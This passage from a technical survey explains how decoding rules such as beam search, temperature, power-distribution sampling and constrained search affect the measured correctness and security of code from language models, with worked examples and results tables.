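If the mode is so often bad, it is odd that beam search worked well in translation for years. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, offer an explanation. They looked for a different goal that beam search achieves exactly, and found one that combines a high sequence probability with a penalty for improbable steps. For greedy decoding (width 1), the goal is to maximise

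log P(y | x) − λ × Σ (uₜ − min uₜ)²

Here uₜ is the surprisal of the token at step t, the negative logarithm of its probability, and min uₜ is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step. λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the best output is the mode, and as λ grows without limit it becomes the output of greedy decoding. Meister and colleagues prove a similar result for larger beam widths, with a penalty on the whole set of outputs in the beam.

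The penalty deals with empty translations. Suppose that the end token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and that there is a 20-token translation whose every token is the most probable at its step, with a probability of 0.6. The full translation has a probability of about 0.00004, so exact search without the penalty returns the empty one. But the empty translation's only token has a surprisal of 6.9, compared with 0.5 for the most probable token, so any λ above about 0.08 ranks the full translation higher. An ordinary beam search of moderate width usually avoids the empty translation too, because several other first tokens have probabilities above 0.001 and push it out of the beam.

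Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly across the words. In their translation experiments, outputs with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores, and exact search with a penalty for uneven surprisal did about as well as beam search. This supports a weaker form of the original argument, in which beam search works because it looks for probable outputs while avoiding very improbable steps.

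It is unclear how far this applies to code. A preference for sentences whose words are about equally predictable need not extend to programs, where a nearly certain colon can follow a condition that could have taken many forms. The penalty also doesn't stop a loop once it has started, because each repeated token is then the most probable one available and its penalty is zero.

### Better modes after excluding bad outputs

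Stahlberg and Byrne saw empty modes as a serious failing of the model, but Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a model could learn its data perfectly and still have a bad mode. Suppose one in 1,000 functions in the training data has only `pass` as its body, and the rest are spread evenly over 10,000 working versions. A perfect model gives the `pass` version a probability of 0.001 and each working version about 0.0001. The most probable program therefore does nothing, even though 99.9% of sampled programs work.

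Yoshida and colleagues calculate that the more good outputs there are, the less noise it takes to make the mode bad. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations and the noise consists of ten bad outputs, the mode stays good until a third of the data is noise. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, the ten bad outputs must make up less than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data for the mode to stay good. By the survey's definition, a model with a bad mode has made a model error, because it gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. Yoshida and colleagues use the term for a failure to match the data, which has not happened here. Training the model to fit the same data more closely would therefore not remove the problem.

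Other kinds of noise harm samples but don't affect the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. The arithmetic is the same as in the coin example, but here the unusual output is the one people want. In code, the mode may be helpful when other outputs differ from it by scattered mistakes, such as a wrong index, and unhelpful when good programs vary a lot and bad ones are all alike.

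Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the exact modes, or most probable outputs, of larger models. For LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions and answers. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly replies to factual questions that have a single answer. This fits the argument, since the probability is divided among few good answers. By the same reasoning, the mode should be more reliable for a one-line function than for a long program that could be written in many ways.

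They propose excluding the bad outputs and looking for the most probable one that remains. In translation, they fixed the output's length, up to 12 tokens, and found that the most probable output of that length was nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient. For LLaMA-7B, they trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the result would be good, and added the logarithm of its prediction to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the new outputs in 55.0% of comparisons and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5%, with the rest tied. However, the classifier was trained on general quality ratings, so it may have improved the answers in other ways besides removing empty and repetitive ones.

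*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but still looks for uses for methods that seek the most probable output. Program synthesis systems already exclude bad outputs when they return the most probable program that reproduces all the examples.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole programs

Between plain sampling and a search for the mode there is a middle course, which is to make probable outputs more probable and keep some randomness. This can be done in two ways that are easy to confuse. Temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately. The alternative raises the probability of every complete program to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

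P_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible programs y′. The result is called the power distribution. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the tokens and an α of 2 squares those of the programs, so the two might seem equivalent. In the database example they push in opposite directions:

| Sampling method | Insecure lookup | Secure lookup | Deletes the table |
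|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 59.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 37.6% | 58.0% | 4.4% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 70.9% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 13.5% | 86.0% | 0.5% |

Temperature acts on the first token, before the insecure opening has divided into three spellings, so it widens the gap between that opening's 0.5 and the secure opening's 0.4. The power distribution compares finished programs, and squaring their probabilities reduces the share of a behaviour that is split among several. The squares for the three insecure programs add up to 0.085, while the square for the main secure program alone is 0.130. As the sharpening gets stronger, temperature approaches greedy decoding, which writes an insecure query, and the power distribution approaches the mode, which is secure. If there were one insecure spelling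 and three secure ones, the power distribution could favour the insecure query instead.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that temperature sampling and sampling from the power distribution differ in general. They argue that the power distribution should help with reasoning because it favours a token that leads to a few very probable outputs over one that leads to many improbable ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, describes the difference as local versus global normalisation, since temperature sampling rescales probabilities at every step and the power distribution rescales them once over all complete outputs.

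That global sum has too many terms to compute, so Karan and Du use an approximate method, Metropolis–Hastings, which needs only the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version at random. The chance of keeping the new one depends on the ratio of their sequence probabilities, raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each version. After ten attempted rewrites, it moves to the next block.

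The researchers tested this with α = 4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. The table shows the share of problems each model solved with one answer. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which they applied here using only maths problems.

| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution | After GRPO on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
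| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The gains over plain sampling are between 24 and 52 percentage points, but low temperature alone accounts for about two thirds to three quarters of them. Low-temperature sampling is the fairer baseline, and the gains over it are 6, 10 and 15 points. The smallest gain is ten problems out of 164, and at that accuracy the standard error of a single score is about 4 points. Still, all three models improved, so whole-program probability seems to carry useful information about whether code works. The comparison with GRPO is less informative about code because the GRPO training was on maths.

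These results support only part of the case for beam search. Karan and Du sampled from a sharpened distribution instead of searching for its most probable output. On maths problems, they found that α = 4 worked best and that accuracy changed little above α = 2. They caution that maximising probability outright does not necessarily give the best reasoning.

The method also requires much more computation than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens for maths answers of average length, and the factor grows with answer length. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute much of the waste to rewriting from random positions when outputs diverge at only a few uncertain tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution by extending several unfinished outputs in parallel, somewhat as beam search does. It ran 7 to 40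 times faster than the original method and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, including HumanEval.

Zhang and colleagues found less benefit when they tested Karan and Du's sampler on maths. On a standard set of 500 problems, it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On harder competition problems, it gave no consistent gain. The share of answers ending in repetition also rose there from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

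## How decoding changes measured coding ability

The HumanEval scores for the power distribution counted one answer per problem. Many evaluations let a model write several programs per problem and count the problem as solved if any program passes the tests. The number of attempts changes which decoding rule looks best, which explains much of the disagreement over whether beam search helps with code.

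### Pass@k

The standard measure of coding ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. For a single problem, pass@1 is the probability p that a program generated under the chosen decoding rule passes all the tests. If the samples are independent, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on Python code from GitHub. The paper shows three HumanEval problems that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solves in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Over these three, pass@1 averages about 36% and pass@100 about 80%, because with a hundred attempts the model is almost certain to solve the second problem and has a 39% chance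 of solving the third. Pass@1 therefore mostly reflects how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@100 mostly reflects how many it can solve at all.

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate it from samples. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy result, so Chen and colleagues draw n = 200, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

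where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no passing one. Suppose that n is 5, c is 2 and k is 2. There are ten possible pairs, and three of them consist of two failing programs, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Putting the observed pass rate into the earlier formula instead underestimates pass@2 on average. Here, a rate of 2/5 gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. To see the bias, consider a true p of 0.5, for which pass@2 is 0.75. If the evaluator draws only two programs, there is a 25% chance that neither passes, a 50% chance that exactly one passes, and a 25% chance that both pass. The earlier formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, which averages 0.625 when weighted by their chances. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

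With n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) is about 9 × 10⁵⁸, so software multiplies the fraction out term by term:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    return 1 - prod(1 - k / i for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1))
```

The pass@k estimator assumes independent draws from one distribution, but the programs in a beam are not drawn independently. When a paper reports pass@5 for beam search, a problem counts as solved if at least one of the five programs in the final list passes.

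### Temperature and the number of attempts

Suppose a benchmark has two problems and each program is a single token. On problem 1, the model gives the correct program a probability of 0.4 and each of six wrong programs 0.1. On problem 2, it gives the correct program 0.2 and one wrong program 0.8.

| Measure | Temperature | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
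| Pass@1 | 0.5 | 73% | 6% | 39% |
| Pass@10 | 1 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| Pass@10 | 0.5 | 100% | 45% | 73% |

Lowering the temperature helps on problem 1, where the model's mistakes are spread over many different programs, and hurts on problem 2, where its most likely program is wrong. With one attempt per problem, the gain on problem 1 is larger than the loss on problem 2. With ten attempts, the model solves problem 1 at either temperature, so lowering the temperature only hurts its result on problem 2.

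Chen and colleagues found this trade-off in Codex. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, both with a top-p threshold of 0.95. Other evaluators adopted these temperatures. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which tests code models in many programming languages, uses 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10 and pass@100, with 200 programs at each temperature. *Code Llama* (2023), which describes a family of code models from Meta, also reports that as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.8, pass@1 got worse while pass@10 and pass@100 improved.

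The best temperature depends on the model, however. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 already lowered pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, probably because the outputs became too varied to be correct. The trade-off and its upper limit also appear in diffusion models, which fill in tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025), LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% on both pass@1 and pass@5 at the lowest temperature. As the temperature rose, pass@5 increased to 59.6% while pass@1 fell to 40.2%. At the highest temperature, pass@5 was 13.7% and pass@1 was 4.3%.

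Evaluators often test a model at several temperatures and report the best score, which slightly favors models tested at more temperatures. When Chen and colleagues compared Codex with two open models, they reported the best of three temperatures for GPT-Neo and the best of two for GPT-J.

Using a single temperature for a whole program is a compromise. *Improving Code Generation by Dynamic Temperature Sampling* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed AdapT sampling, which raises the temperature only at the start of a block of code, where the model has to choose between, say, a loop and a `return`. With 15 attempts, AdapT raised the HumanEval score of CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter model, from 36.0% at the best fixed temperature to 40.9%, but a smaller model, CodeGen-2B, scored 43.9% either way. With one attempt, AdapT scored about the same as greedy decoding on both models and clearly better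 only on a third, InCoder-6B. Part of AdapT's advantage may come from having two temperatures to tune instead of one.

In the toy benchmark, lowering the temperature raised pass@1 and lowered pass@10 without changing what the network had learned. Further training could change the distribution in the same way. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning had roughly this effect. The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up, and sometimes overtook them, when both had many attempts. On this reading, which is disputed, the training makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find and does not add new ones.

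Such comparisons call for caution for two reasons. A trained model with a sharper distribution probably needs a higher temperature to do its best over many attempts, so using one temperature for both models can favour the base model. And with enough attempts, a model may pass weak tests by luck. If it cannot solve a problem but writes a wrong program that passes the tests in 1% of attempts, its pass@100 on that problem is 63%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) compared HumanEval with a version that has stricter tests. Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. These are the largest drops among the models tested, so they don't prove that every model lost more at 100 attempts, but we would expect this pattern if more attempts produced more lucky passes.

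### Beam search against sampling

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known result against beam search in code. The paper introduced MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems with three tests each, and used 500 of them to test general language models from Google with up to 137 billion parameters. For each problem, the prompt showed a few solved examples, and the model wrote 80 programs at a temperature of 0.5. The largest model solved nearly 60% of the problems at least once, but only about 17% of its programs passed.

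Many of the solved problems had only one or two correct programs among the 80. A problem with one correct program in 80 has an estimated pass@1 of 1.25% and a pass@10 of 12.5%. If 1.25% is the true rate, a second batch of 80 would contain no correct program 37% of the time. Some programs also passed the original tests without solving the problem. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems, the number solved fell from 33 to 29, and in rare cases a program had hard-coded the answer that a test expected.

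"Program Synthesis with Large Language Models" compares beam search with sampling at several temperatures on a 137-billion-parameter model, counting the problems solved as the model generates more programs for each one. Low temperatures solved the most problems with one program each, but with ten, higher temperatures had begun to solve more. Beam search did worse than every temperature tested because it often repeated lines of code endlessly.

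Earlier systems that used beam search on code successfully did one narrow task and wrote short outputs. ATLAS, for example, wrote a single test assertion, and one line leaves little room for a repetitive loop to develop. Users of these systems could also make good use of a ranked list. Austin and colleagues instead used a general model whose training data included no source code files, and web pages containing code made up less than 1% of that data.

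In later experiments on models trained for code, or on much more code, beam search did better when the model got one attempt. *Towards Better Code Generation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares greedy decoding with beam search of width 3 on eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Beam search scored higher in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other two. On average it added 3.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.8 on the first 200 problems of MBPP. The table gives HumanEval scores for four of the models, and its last column shows AdaDec, the paper's proposed method.

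| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search, width 3 | AdaDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 38.4% | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | 66.5% | 71.3% |

AdaDec searches only where the model is unsure. At each step it calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution,

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

which is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. If the entropy is below a threshold learned for that model, AdaDec takes the most probable token, as greedy decoding does. If it is above, AdaDec takes the three most probable tokens, extends each by five more tokens with greedy decoding, and keeps the one whose continuation has the highest average log probability. This happened at between 4% and 12% of steps.

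He et al. developed AdaDec after locating the token at which failed programs first went wrong. A typical error was a `>` where the correct solution had `>=`. In 46 failed programs, the median entropy was 1.26 at the wrong token and 0.03 elsewhere. AdaDec did about as well as beam search on average, which suggests that most of the benefit of a narrow beam comes from a few uncertain tokens. AdapT instead makes the choice at uncertain tokens more random. This suits measures that allow several attempts, since each attempt can make a different choice at those tokens. AdaDec is better suited to measures that allow only one attempt, where the model needs to make the best choice the first time.

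Output lengths help explain the conflict with Austin and colleagues. On MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B wrote an average of 341 tokens per problem with greedy decoding, under a limit of 512, and only 81 with beam search, which raised its score from 12.0% to 20.5%. Greedy decoding probably ran to the limit on many problems, so here greedy decoding produced the endless outputs, and beam search avoided them by finding programs that ended.

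The number of programs matters too. Princis, Sharma and David (2026), in *TreeCoder*, give scores for CodeLlama-7B on MBPP with one program and with five, using the Hugging Face software:

| Decoding rule | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 51.7% | 61.0% |
| Sampling | 38.4% | 62.0% |

Beam search scores 13 points higher than sampling with one program per problem, but one point lower with five. The four extra programs add 24 points for sampling and only 9 for beam search, as one would expect if the programs in a beam are near-duplicates that tend to fail together. Sampling was also ahead in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, where the experiments generated 18 programs per problem and chose one by running them all. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 38.9% with sampling and 36.6% with beam search.

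Most of these results fit a pattern in which a narrow beam helps when a code model has to give one answer, and sampling matches or overtakes it when the model can give many. This pattern doesn't fully explain the results of Austin and colleagues, whose beam search did worse than sampling at every number of programs. The rest is most likely due to the model's limited training on code and the wide beam needed to return many programs, but no one has varied these separately.

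The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Princis and colleagues report four scores for CodeLlama-7B on MBPP with ordinary, unconstrained sampling, each from a different experiment, ranging from 32.3% to 49.6%. This spread is wider than the gap between beam search and sampling in the table above. Comparisons between decoding rules are reliable only within one experiment, where the prompt, the problems and the length limit stay the same.

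### Choosing one program from many

A user who asks for a function normally wants one program and often has no tests for choosing among candidates. Pass@k describes an ideal case in which someone picks a correct program whenever there is one. Chen and colleagues measured how far real selection falls short of this using Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. They drew 100 programs for each HumanEval problem at a temperature of 0.8. A single program solved 37.7% of the problems, and at least one of the 100 was correct for 77.5%. Picking the program with the highest average log probability per token solved 44.5%, achieving about a sixth of the gain possible from perfect selection.

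Picking by the summed log probability could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because the sum favours the shortest of a hundred very different programs. Beam search without a length correction maximises the same sum, but programs in a narrow beam tend to share a beginning and be of similar length, which leaves less room for this bias. The beam search in TreeCoder ranks programs by their plain probability, and it scored 51.0%, almost the same as the Hugging Face version.

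Running the programs gives better information than their probabilities do. The method in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, called DiffCodeGen, needs no tests from the user. It works as follows:

1. It collects 18 programs for the same prompt, by sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p threshold of 0.95, by beam search, or by rewording the prompt.
2. It takes one of the programs and uses a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, to build a set of inputs.
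3. It runs all 18 programs on these inputs and defines the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which they behave differently.
4. It divides the programs into two groups by distance, and from the larger group returns the program closest to all the others.

This method is close to minimum Bayes risk decoding, but it measures similarity by what programs do, so differences in how they are written don't matter. It can still fail when the most common behaviour among the model's programs is wrong, as on problem 2 of the toy benchmark. With sampled programs, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 29.4% to 38.9% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 nano, a small model from OpenAI, from 88.5% to 91.2%. Most of the gain came from the first few programs. GPT-4.1 nano scored 47.4% with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18.

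The experiments include beam search only for the two Qwen models, whose weights are public. Commercial APIs for closed models do not offer the control over decoding that beam search needs, so outside evaluators measure sampled outputs, sometimes with an added step that selects among them. Beam search results for code in 2026 come from models that researchers can run themselves, which are mostly small. The models in *TreeCoder* have 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

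### Searching with grammar, tests and other scores

Beam search can rank or reject unfinished programs by something other than their probability. The simplest addition is a constraint, a check that returns 1 if an unfinished program is still acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Princis and colleagues multiply the probability of each possible next token by the result of the check and rescale:

P′(v | text) = P(v | text) × Φ(text + v) / Σ P(u | text) × Φ(text + u)

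Here Φ is the check, which might be whether the code so far can still become valid Python, and the sum runs over all tokens u. In practice, only a handful of candidate tokens are checked at each step, because running a parser on every token in the vocabulary would take too long.

Masking tokens in this way guarantees that the output obeys the rule, provided the search finds a way to finish, but it can distort the model's distribution. In the `is_even` example, a rule forbidding the `%` operator would leave three of the six programs, with a total probability of 0.16. The middle column shows the result of sampling whole programs from the model and discarding those that break the rule, and the right-hand column shows the result of masking `%` at each step.

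| What follows `return` | Result | Whole programs filtered | Tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `not n & 1` | correct | 62.5% | 40% |
| `n & 1 == 0` | correct | 18.75% | 30% |
| `n & 1` | inverted | 18.75% | 30% |

The model begins with `n` 60% of the time, and masking doesn't change this because `n` breaks no rule. But after `n` the model would nearly always choose `%`, and the mask forces a continuation that had a probability of only 10%. After `not n`, the permitted continuation had a probability of 25%. Masking doesn't account for this difference, so it raises the share of inverted functions from about 19% to 30%. An evaluator would therefore see more mistakes from the same network.

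Filtering whole programs avoids the distortion, but here it would discard 84% of them. Princis and colleagues also test ASAp, a method by Park and colleagues. For each unfinished program, ASAp estimates the probability that the model will finish it within the rule. The estimates start at 1 and fall as samples fail to finish within the rule. In the example, they would settle at 0.1 after `n` and 0.25 after `not`. Multiplying them by the probabilities of the two openings gives 0.06 and 0.1, so ASAp would eventually choose `not` 62.5% of the time, the same share as filtering would give.

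Constraints on a model's output can change its score for reasons that have little to do with programming. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model trained to reason before answering, scored close to zero under beam search because it surrounded its code with explanations, even when instructed not to. When Princis and colleagues required the answer to start with `def` and contain no capital letters after the first line, the model solved 54.6% of the problems. The rule is crude. Taken literally, it also bans `True`, `False` and `None`, so the model has to find other ways to write many ordinary functions.

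Checks that run the code have a much larger effect than checks on its grammar. The next table shows CodeLlama-7B's results on MBPP with up to five programs in progress at once. In the last two rows, the constraints are that the program has valid syntax, contains no comments and passes the tests.

| Decoding rule | Constraints | Problems solved | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | none | 32.3% | 2.3 |
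| Sampling | valid syntax | 34.0% | 2.4 |
| Sampling | valid types and syntax | 47.5% | 27.1 |
| Sampling | passes the public tests | 60.0% | 3.9 |
| Beam search | all three | 63.0% | 16.1 |
| ASAp | all three | 68.9% | 84.1 |

The public tests are those that also appear in the prompt. A problem counts as solved only if its program passes these and a set of private tests that the search cannot use. Tests can run only on complete programs, so with sampling the constraint mostly works by discarding finished programs that fail. Sampling with this constraint scores 60.0%, close to the 62.0% that the same model got for pass@5 with plain sampling. Users who have tests do benefit, but the gain comes largely from allowing several attempts, so comparing 60.0% with another model's pass@1 would be unfair.

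ASAp's lead also depends on a generous time limit. When Princis and colleagues tuned each method for a limit of about ten seconds per problem, ASAp solved 49.9% of the test problems and beam search solved 57.8%. Sequential Monte Carlo did best, at 59.2%. It samples several programs in parallel and replaces any that break a rule with copies of the rest. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, adding the public tests to beam search raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 22.8% to 32.2% and doubled the time taken.

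A learned scorer can replace tests when there are none. Yoshida and colleagues, for example, added a classifier to beam search for general instructions, and a similar model could predict from an unfinished function whether the finished one will work. Such a scorer makes mistakes, and a wider search is more likely to find programs that score well because of them. Tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree, as the harder tests for HumanEval and MBPP showed.

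Watermarking changes the probabilities to mark code as machine-written rather than to improve it. At every step, it adds a fixed amount to the logits of a random part of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens. Software that knows which tokens were green can later count them. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) tests watermarks on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with both top-p sampling and beam search, and uses pass@1 to measure the harm to the code.

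The harm a watermark does should depend on the decoding rule. Suppose the watermark adds 2 to the logit of every green token, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct token, which is not green, and 0.01 to a wrong green token. The watermark raises the wrong token's probability to about 0.07. Greedy decoding still picks the correct token every time, but the chance that plain sampling picks it at 20 such points in a row falls from 82% to 24%. Code has many points like this because its grammar often leaves one sensible option. Yu and colleagues' method therefore adds the bonus only to grammatically valid green tokens, and makes it larger for names and values than for keywords and operators.

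## How decoding changes the measured rate of security flaws

A program can pass every functional test and still be insecure, like the lookup in the database-query example. Evaluators therefore check security separately, often with a static analyser, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. They classify flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that lists SQL injection as CWE-89. The flaw rate they measure depends on the decoding rule and on how they count the programs.

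### The top suggestion and all the suggestions

In an early and much-cited study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then ran on a descendant of Codex. They wrote 54 unfinished programs that Copilot could complete securely or insecurely, covering 18 weaknesses. They asked for 25 suggestions per program, dropped duplicates and code that would not compile, and checked the rest with the CodeQL analyser or by hand. Of the 1,084 remaining programs, 477 (44.0%) were vulnerable. Copilot scored each suggestion by combining the probabilities of its tokens and showed the highest-scoring one first. That top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 cases (44.4%).

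Overall, top suggestions were vulnerable about as often as suggestions in general, but in 11 of the 54 cases the top suggestion was vulnerable when most were not, or safe when most were vulnerable. For a web page that pings an address typed in by the user, 15 of 23 suggestions were vulnerable, but the top one was safe. For a page that serves images from a folder, only 5 of 23 were vulnerable, but the top one was among them. In two smaller experiments in the same paper, the totals differed, in opposite directions. Across 17 variants of an SQL prompt, 37% of all suggestions and 24% of top suggestions were vulnerable. Across 18 tasks in Verilog, a language for designing hardware, the figures were 28% and 39%.

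A single output can also exaggerate the effect of a small change in the prompt. With the original SQL prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable and the top one was safe. When Pearce and colleagues replaced "remove" with "delete" in a comment, 9 of 25 were vulnerable, including the top one. The measured rate would therefore rise from 0% to 100% if only the top suggestion were counted, but from 24% to 36% if all were.

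The same caution applies to recent work that uses greedy decoding. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests how small edits to a prompt affect the security of the generated code. Its main experiments use a temperature of 0, and a further check uses 0.8. If security depends on one choice between two tokens, an edit that raises the insecure token's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the output at temperature 0 from secure to insecure, just as an edit that raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 does.

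The Copilot figures are now mostly of historical interest. GitHub did not disclose the default temperature or top-p threshold, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the decoding rule. Pearce and colleagues also did not check whether the programs worked, and they counted as safe some suggestions that built an insecure query but stopped before using it.

### What duplicates do to a security rate

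Removing duplicates, as Pearce and colleagues did, changes what the percentage measures. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes ten programs, nine of them identical and vulnerable and one secure. Removing duplicates leaves one vulnerable and one secure program, so the security rate is 50%, but a user who asks for one program would get a secure one 10% of the time.

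The rate without duplicates also depends on how many programs the evaluator draws. Suppose a model can write only these two programs, the insecure one with probability 0.9 and the secure one with probability 0.1. With one draw, the expected security rate is 10%. With ten draws, the secure program has a 65% chance of appearing at least once, and the expected rate is about 33%. With a hundred draws, the expected rate is 50%. Temperature also distorts the rate. At a temperature of 2, the secure program's probability is 25%, but the expected rate for ten draws is 47%, because both programs nearly always appear.

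Fu and colleagues propose two measures that keep the duplicates and also require the program to work. Suppose that an evaluator draws n programs for a prompt, that c of them pass the tests, and that s of them pass the tests and are secure. Then

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

secure@k_pass = 1 − C(c − s, k) / C(c, k)

Both measures have the same form as the estimator for pass@k. With one attempt, the first is s/n, the share of all programs that are secure and correct, and the second is s/c, the share of correct programs that are secure. If six of ten programs pass and three of those are secure, the measures are 30% and 50%. The second is undefined when no program passes. Fu and colleagues set it to 0 in that case, which has a large effect when the decoding rule changes.

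### Top-p sampling against beam sampling

To apply these measures, Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts covering 34 weaknesses in C, C++ and Python. They adapted 31 of the prompts from Pearce and colleagues and rewrote vague ones so that a test could check the result. For example, one prompt asked for code that reads text into memory, and they added an instruction to print the text. They ran two analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, and counted a program as vulnerable if either flagged it.

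They then ran seven open models with top-p sampling and with beam sampling, the randomised variant of beam search. The settings were a temperature of 0.4, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a beam width of 25. Each figure below is an average over ten runs of ten programs per prompt. Each cell gives the top-p result first and the beam sampling result second.

| Model | Correct | Secure and correct | Secure among correct |
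|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 49.9% → 61.4% | 26.1% → 33.8% | 40.9% → 37.3% |
| SVEN | 43.0% → 55.2% | 29.1% → 36.3% | 51.8% → 40.8% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 70.8% → 77.6% | 38.9% → 46.1% | 52.1% → 47.9% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 73.9% → 78.4% | 43.6% → 50.5% | 54.3% → 51.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.4% → 82.2% | 46.5% → 49.9% | 57.9% → 50.4% |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 78.8% → 80.7% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 56.1% → 47.4% |
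| CodeLlama-34B | 75.5% → 81.7% | 44.5% → 49.0% | 53.5% → 49.7% |

Beam sampling produced more programs that were both secure and correct for six of the seven models and made no difference for DeepseekCoder. But the values in the last column fell for all seven, so the same outputs could support a claim that beam sampling makes code either more or less secure.

Scoring a prompt as 0% secure when it has no correct programs probably explains much of this conflict. Programs from a beam tend to be alike, so the ten programs for a prompt are more likely to fail together. Suppose top-p sampling produces one correct program in ten for a prompt, and that program is secure, while beam sampling produces no correct programs. The share of correct programs that are secure drops from 100% to 0% for that prompt, although there is only one fewer correct program.

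Dividing the "secure and correct" rate by the "correct" rate avoids the problem, because it gives the percentage of correct programs across all prompts that were also secure. For CodeGen, this percentage was 52% with top-p sampling and 55% with beam sampling. With beam sampling, it was higher for four of the seven models and lower for three, and the difference was about 5 points at most. Beam sampling therefore mainly increased the number of correct programs and had little effect on how often those programs were secure.

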